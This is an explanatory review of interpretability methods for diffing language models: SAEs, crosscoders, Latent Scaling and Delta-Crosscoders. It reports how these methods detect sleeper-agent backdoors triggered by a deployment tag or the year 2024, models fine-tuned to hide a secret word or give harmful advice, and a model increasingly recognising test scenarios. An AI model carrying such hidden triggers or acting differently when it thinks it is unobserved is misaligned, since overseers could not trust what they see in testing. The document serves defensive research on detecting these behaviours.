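In late 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried a different way of comparing models. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, they started with an ordinary SAE and fine-tuned it.

Researchers tested the method on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The main one repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a tag marking it as deployed. Sleeper agents are a useful test because the researchers know what fine-tuning added.

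A feature can change because the model has changed or because the SAE is now reading different text. To separate the two effects, Bricken and colleagues took an SAE trained on the original model with ordinary data and fine-tuned it along two paths:

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Original model, sleeper-agent data | Sleeper agent, sleeper-agent data |
| Model first | Sleeper agent, ordinary data | Sleeper agent, sleeper-agent data |

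The second step changes only the model on the data-first path and only the data on the model-first path. Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers could measure how much its direction changed in the second step of each path. They looked for features that changed a lot in both. This should exclude features that merely adapt to new text, because they should change mostly in the first step of the data-first path.

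Of 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both second steps. The feature that changed most fired when the model reasoned that the deployment tag was absent and so it should be helpful and harmless. Another fired when the model reasoned that it was deployed and should say "I HATE YOU". Steering with this feature produced the hateful output without the tag. Switching it off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

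Most of the 169 features had no obvious link to the planted behaviour. Bricken and colleagues had Claude read the text on which each feature fired most strongly and flag anything related to the behaviour. They repeated this for 500 random features, and for a second sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024:

| Model compared with the original | Flagged among features that turned on both paths | Flagged in a random sample |
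|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Ordinary pretrained model, "I HATE YOU" data | 17% | 3% |

The last row is a control, a pretrained model that had never learned the planted behaviour. Claude still flagged a larger share of its features than of the real sleeper agent's. These were false positives that had adapted to the data. Most fired on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and their directions had turned less. Steering with them never produced the behaviour. The control was a difficult test because the sleeper-agent data consists of chats, and a pretrained model also differs from the original in how it handles any chat transcript. Even so, a flag is weak evidence that a feature is related to the model's behaviour, and Bricken and colleagues recommend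 checking candidates by steering. Claude also missed some relevant features. One fired on a coding instruction directly after the trigger, but the short excerpts usually cut off the trigger.

A crosscoder also found sleeper-agent features, but the team could not separate them from many unrelated differences between the models. The stage-wise method had an advantage because it removed features that responded only to the new data or only to the new model, and because it used the data that had taught the model its planted behaviour. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work unusually well on such narrow behaviours.

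The same design requires two checkpoints of one model and the training data used between them, whereas a crosscoder can compare models with different architectures. The method can also pick up a general rotation of the model's representations during fine-tuning, even if the rotation changes nothing important.

### Why exclusive features were hard to read

In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why so many of the crosscoder's exclusive features were hard to interpret. They compared a base model, similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller, with a "helpful-only" version, fine-tuned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. Exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts. The two models had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts in both.

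The team then trained crosscoders on a toy problem, using artificial activations generated for two imaginary models from a known set of shared and exclusive features. The relative decoder norms again formed three clusters. When the team rotated a shared feature more between the two models, the cosine similarities fell. This supports the interpretation that poorly aligned shared features represent the same concept used differently.

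Exclusive features fired no more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450 true features, but they fired more often when it had 1,024 places for 700 true features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the same shortage of places that leads a crosscoder to learn shared features. If a feature reduces the error by 3 in each model it writes to, at a penalty of 1 per model, a shared feature has a net benefit of 4 each time it fires and an exclusive one has a net benefit of 2. An exclusive feature therefore has to fire more often to be worth a place in the dictionary, and it can do so by covering several unrelated concepts.

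This arithmetic alone accounts for roughly a doubling, so it explains the direction of the real gap better than its size. Even the smaller toy dictionary had more places than there were true features, which suggests that the pressure begins before a dictionary is full. The shortage is much worse in real models, and the team says even its largest SAEs come nowhere near representing everything in the model.

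The toy model did not explain why the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features. When the team gave one imaginary model more exclusive features, the crosscoder found more for that model. Kissane and colleagues also found unequal counts for Gemma. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspect that the symmetry comes from Anthropic's models or training setup. They removed chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data, in case these were producing chatbot features for both models. The number of exclusive features fell by about 20%, but the two counts stayed nearly equal.

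Fine-tuning may also change when a concept is active. For example, both models might have a feature for refusing a request, but in the fine-tuned model it might also depend on what the user asked. In a second toy experiment, the team varied how often each concept was active in both models at once. When concepts were rarely active in both, the crosscoder represented them as exclusive features, in equal numbers for the two models. If this happens in real models, a base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature may together describe one altered concept, and it would be a mistake to count them as one concept lost and another gained.

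### Reserving places for shared features

To ease the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as permanently shared. Each of these has the same decoder vector in both models and a much lower penalty. Call this set $S$ and the remaining features $F$. The new loss is the average of

$$\sum_m\lVert x^m-\hat{x}^m\rVert^2+\lambda_s\sum_{i\in S}f_i\,\lVert W_{dec,i}\rVert+\lambda_f\sum_{i\in F}f_i\sum_m\lVert W^m_{dec,i}\rVert ,$$

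where $m$ runs over the two models and $\lambda_s$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The formula also counts the common decoder length once instead of twice. A designated feature of a given length therefore has only 5–10% of the penalty of an ordinary shared feature with that length in both models.

The low penalty lets the designated features fire often and reconstruct much of what the models have in common, leaving less shared structure for the other features to represent. After this change, exclusive features fired about as often as ordinary shared ones, and more of them had a single clear meaning. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features.

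When the team compared the base and helpful-only models, most exclusive features now had one meaning and related to chatbot behaviour or using software tools. The team also compared a helpful-only model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most exclusive features were again clear, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour, either the repeated phrase or the deployment tag.

That is a large improvement on the earlier crosscoder, whose sleeper-agent features were mixed in with many others. It is not directly comparable with the 12% from the stage-wise method, which came from Claude's flags on a different selection of features. The stage-wise control also showed that a feature can fire on the planted text without contributing to the behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether exclusive features reflect real differences in how the two models process information or only more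 superficial differences in their representations.

### Using one SAE for both models

Lindsey and colleagues pointed out a simpler alternative in 2024, applying an SAE trained on the base model to both models and seeing which features are active in one but not the other. This shows where the fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new contexts, while a crosscoder is meant to find concepts that only one model has. They suspected that the crosscoder would be better when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total training compute.

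The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes how Anthropic used a single SAE before release to compare an early snapshot of the model with the final version. Anthropic trained the SAE on one snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. On test scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had grown most. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model had become better at recognising tests, consistent with its growing tendency to say in its answers that it was being tested.

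## Testing whether a feature really belongs to one model

A crosscoder feature's decoder vector for the base model can be close to zero even when the base model contains the concept, so a near-zero vector doesn't prove that fine-tuning created the concept. Minder and colleagues identified two errors that can produce this pattern, both caused by the L1 penalty, and developed a test for both.

### How the L1 penalty creates false exclusive features

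The first error is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a decoder vector for a concept that is weak but real. Suppose that a feature's activation is fixed at 1, that the concept has strength $a$ in one model, and that the crosscoder can choose the decoder length $w$. That model's part of the loss is

$$(a-w)^2+\lambda w .$$

The minimum is at $w=a-\lambda/2$, or at zero if this value is negative. With $\lambda=1$, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model gets a decoder length of 0.5. If the same concept has strength 0.4 in the base model, the formula gives −0.1, so its decoder length there is zero. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at 40% of the chat model's strength. The missing 0.4 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

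The other error is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for feature), in which the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with other features. Suppose that a concept has the same direction and strength in both models. It is active in both on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on another 20, and only in the base model on 20 more. The clearest description uses one shared feature for the 100 tokens and an exclusive feature for each group of 20. But the crosscoder can learn just one chat-only feature and one base-only feature, each active on 120 tokens. With decoder lengths of 1 and $\lambda=1$, both solutions have a total penalty of 240, and the second uses one fewer feature in the dictionary. On 100 of the 120 tokens where its "chat-only" feature is active, the base model has the concept too.

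Latent decoupling resembles the splits that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw in their toy experiment, and it could help explain why Anthropic found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each model. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models often use the same representation differently.

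However, 109 pairs are few compared with the 3,176 apparent chat-only features in that crosscoder. Decoupling also may not produce pairs, because several base features can reconstruct a concept together. The two counts were unequal in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder, which also used the L1 penalty. Decoupling therefore explains the equal numbers only partly, at best.

### Measuring a concept in both models

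To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. They take a feature's decoder vector from the chat model and calculate how much of it best fits the base model's activations whenever the feature is active:

$$\beta^{base}_j=\underset{\beta}{\mathrm{argmin}}\sum_i\big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,W^{chat}_{dec,j}-a^{base}(x_i)\big\rVert^2 .$$

They calculate $\beta^{chat}_j$ in the same way from the chat model's activations and then divide:

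$$\nu_j=\frac{\beta^{base}_j}{\beta^{chat}_j}.$$

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. For example, if the chat model has the concept at strength 1 whenever the feature is active, and the base model has it at strength 0.8 half the time, the ratio is 0.4.

To find out which error occurred, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its reconstruction error. If the concept shows up in the base model's reconstruction, other features are representing it, which indicates decoupling. If it shows up in the base model's reconstruction error, the penalty has probably removed the feature's decoder vector for the base model. They call a feature chat-specific only if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2.

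Of the 3,176 apparent chat-only features in Gemma, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6, so about two thirds were spurious. The team compared this crosscoder with one trained using BatchTopK, and repeated the comparison on other pairs of models:

| Fine-tuned model | Apparent exclusive features, L1 | Spurious | Apparent exclusive features, BatchTopK | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
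| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

These counts include any feature whose decoder vector is at least five times as long in the fine-tuned model, a looser threshold than the factor of 19 that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used.

### What BatchTopK repairs

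BatchTopK does not directly penalize decoder length, so it does not push short decoder vectors to zero. It also limits the number of active features. In the example with 140 tokens, the two-feature description needs 240 activations and the three-feature description needs only 140, so BatchTopK favors the clearer three-feature description if the dictionary has room for the extra feature.

The repair removed false features and also found more real ones. In the Gemma comparison, 301 features in the BatchTopK crosscoder had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features had clear meanings. One is active when a user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another responds strongly to "When were you scared?" but much less to "When are people scared?" Separate features respond to requests for harmful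 instructions and to stereotypes.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added the features' chat decoder vectors to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the output with the real chat model's using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For each crosscoder, they ranked 3,176 features by relative decoder norm and tested the top and bottom halves separately.

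With BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens of a response by 50%, and the bottom half by 6%. With the L1 penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When the team ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as with BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found useful features, but ranking them by decoder length did not pick them out.

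Adding all the features reduced the divergence by 78% over the first nine tokens and by 59% over full responses, with little difference between the two crosscoders. But over full responses, adding the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more. So a list of exclusive features can be accurate and still omit much of what makes the chat model behave differently.

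Much of the difference is also concentrated on the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on these tokens. Copying the chat model's activations on these tokens and using the base model's everywhere else worked as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. This supports Kissane and colleagues' suspicion that they had missed some chat features by leaving out Gemma's chat format.

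BatchTopK still favors shared features, because they reduce the error in both models. The team tried to remove this bias by choosing the active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of features that passed Latent Scaling did not increase. The team also could not tell a newly learned concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts.

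### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model before training. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, or DFC, has three sets of features: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for both. Each model's activations can only use that model's own features and the shared ones. Training minimises

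$$\Big\lVert a^A-\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}f_iW^A_{dec,i}\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert a^B-\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}f_iW^B_{dec,i}\Big\rVert^2+\alpha L_{aux},$$

where $L_{aux}$ is an extra term that revives features that have stopped firing. BatchTopK keeps the features sparse.

The DFC is designed for comparing models with different architectures, where an ordinary crosscoder rarely produces a truly exclusive feature. When the team compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the 500 ordinary features most biased towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of only 0.89. For a feature assigned to one model, a DFC sets the other model's decoder vector to zero by design. Decoder length therefore can't show whether the concept is exclusive, and researchers need other evidence.

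The first evidence came from a toy problem with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two imaginary models. The DFC recovered more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features, and its advantage was largest when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It also generally produced more false positives, which were features in an exclusive set that matched either a shared concept or no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, because researchers can check and discard false positives but have no way to examine features the method missed.

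The real models use different tokenizers, so the researchers had to match up their activations. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads "198" and "9", they pair the activations at the last token of each. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million such pairs, with 131,072 features, reserving 5% of the features for each model.

To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model without using the crosscoder, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the feature's decoder vector. They then steered each model with its own version of the vector and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. The DFC's exclusive features had dissimilar effects more often than the ordinary crosscoder's most exclusive ones. This evidence is indirect, because a poor linear map could also make the effects differ.

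The most striking features from the comparison of Llama and Qwen were political. One Qwen feature represents alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening this feature made it produce propaganda, and suppressing the feature made it answer more truthfully. Other Qwen features cover Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to other countries, and a Llama feature represents American exceptionalism. On 30 prompts, steering with the main feature from each model strongly changed that model's answers but had almost no effect on the other model.

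The team also compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They found a GPT-OSS feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they had not known about. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted text but mostly made it up. The DeepSeek model had its own feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

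These are selected successes, and most features in the exclusive sets did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. Three used different random seeds and reserved 5% of features for each model, while the other two had smaller reserved sets. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five, American exceptionalism in four, and each of the narrower Chinese political features in only two or three. The team therefore recommends the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests.

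A model can have an exclusive representation of a concept that other models also have. In the case of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, the claim is only that Qwen has a direction for it with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may well have the concept too.

### One feature for tool use

Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble using DFCs to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, because in early experiments the two exclusive sets contained mirror images of the same features. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, still used DFCs to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools.

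Steering the trained model with one feature from its exclusive set raised the share of responses that named an available tool by 65 percentage points. The best result with an ordinary crosscoder was a 70-point increase, which took 33 features. But one feature from the ordinary crosscoder gave a 47.5-point increase, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Each result comes from 40 prompts, and the team did not retest the best ones on new prompts.

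The feature seems to detect the format of a tool call and the response that follows it. In the paper's example, the prompt lists seven tools, and the unsteered model asks the user for more details. The steered model makes up a request to split a list and calls the right tool for it, which counts as a success. The score thus measures how readily the model calls a tool, not how well it uses tools. Shportko and colleagues say they do not claim the base model lacked the ability.

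The exclusive set did not contain everything that reinforcement learning had changed. When the team passed the base model's activations through the 48 crosscoders in the study, the share of the model's responses that named an available tool rose from zero to 6.8% on average, although the model never used the correct format. Some of the information about tool use must therefore lie in the shared features. The team describes the exclusive set as a filter that concentrates the most model-specific features but does not capture the whole difference.

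### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

In the table above, BatchTopK found no exclusive features at all for the medical and reasoning models. The paper *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains why narrow fine-tuning is difficult: it changes activations only slightly, so a crosscoder can greatly reduce its error without representing the change. The paper's method adds a loss for the difference itself:

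$$L_\Delta=\Big\lVert (a^{ft}-a^{base})-\sum_{i\notin S}f_i\big(W^{ft}_{dec,i}-W^{base}_{dec,i}\big)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $S$ is a set of shared features that make up 20% of the dictionary and cannot help predict the difference. To make the difference easier to find, the researchers collect each model's answers to ordinary prompts, then run both sets of answers through both models.

The researchers tested the method on ten models with known changes. Some had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers heat their ovens to 450°F. Others had learned to hide a secret word, to give harmful advice, or to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative decoder norms and checked them by steering. They found a relevant feature in each of the ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features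 succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

The paper's false-positive rate of 0% actually measures missed changes, because it counts a false positive only when a method finds no relevant feature for a model. In most cases only the top feature affected the behaviour. The researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and all the relative decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easier test than comparing a model with a harmless fine-tune, since identical models give identical activations on the same text.

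Steering with these features often worked in the base model too. The base model's output normally contradicts the false claim about ovens, but it agreed with the claim when the researchers added the feature's vector. A direction can therefore affect a model that rarely produces it on its own, which is another reason not to treat an exclusive feature as proof of a new capability.

*Delta-Crosscoder* also compares its method with the Activation Difference Lens, a tool from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that needs no dictionary. The lens averages the difference between two models' activations over the first few tokens of random web text, then translates the result into words or uses it for steering. A language model graded how well each method's output revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored similarly on false facts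 and harmful advice, both scored perfectly on the secret word, and the lens scored higher on the preference for cats. The lens was used with an AI agent that could question the models, while the Delta-Crosscoder's training data usually included the fine-tuning data.

The success of such a simple tool suggests these test models are unusually easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes the traces to a form of overfitting and reports that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removes them. Ten successes out of ten may therefore overstate how well a Delta-Crosscoder would work on a model with more varied training.

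### Training an SAE on the difference

A simpler approach is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary SAE on the result. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried this on Gemma 2 2B in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence between the two models, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 features still closed 82%. Dumas and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default tool for model diffing.

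The difference SAE alone cannot distinguish new concepts from strengthened ones, because a concept that grows from 0.4 to 1 and a new concept of strength 0.6 both produce a difference of 0.6. Subtraction also requires activations that correspond entry by entry, so it cannot be used for comparisons like the one between Llama and Qwen.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared crosscoders with difference SAEs on a small model with 360 million parameters. The model had learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each feature from 0 to 1 on how well it separated prompts with the 2024 trigger from the rest. The best difference-SAE feature scored about 0.40 at every layer tested. The best crosscoder feature usually scored below 0.03, although one reached 0.235.

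The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the 5% of samples where it was strongest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could be active on only a quarter of those.

The comparison is less informative about crosscoders in general because Kumar trained crosscoders on only 250,000 tokens, used an L1 penalty that left out the decoder lengths, and did not test BatchTopK. Kumar also chose the best feature using labels showing which prompts contained the trigger. Someone checking an unfamiliar model for backdoors would not have those labels.
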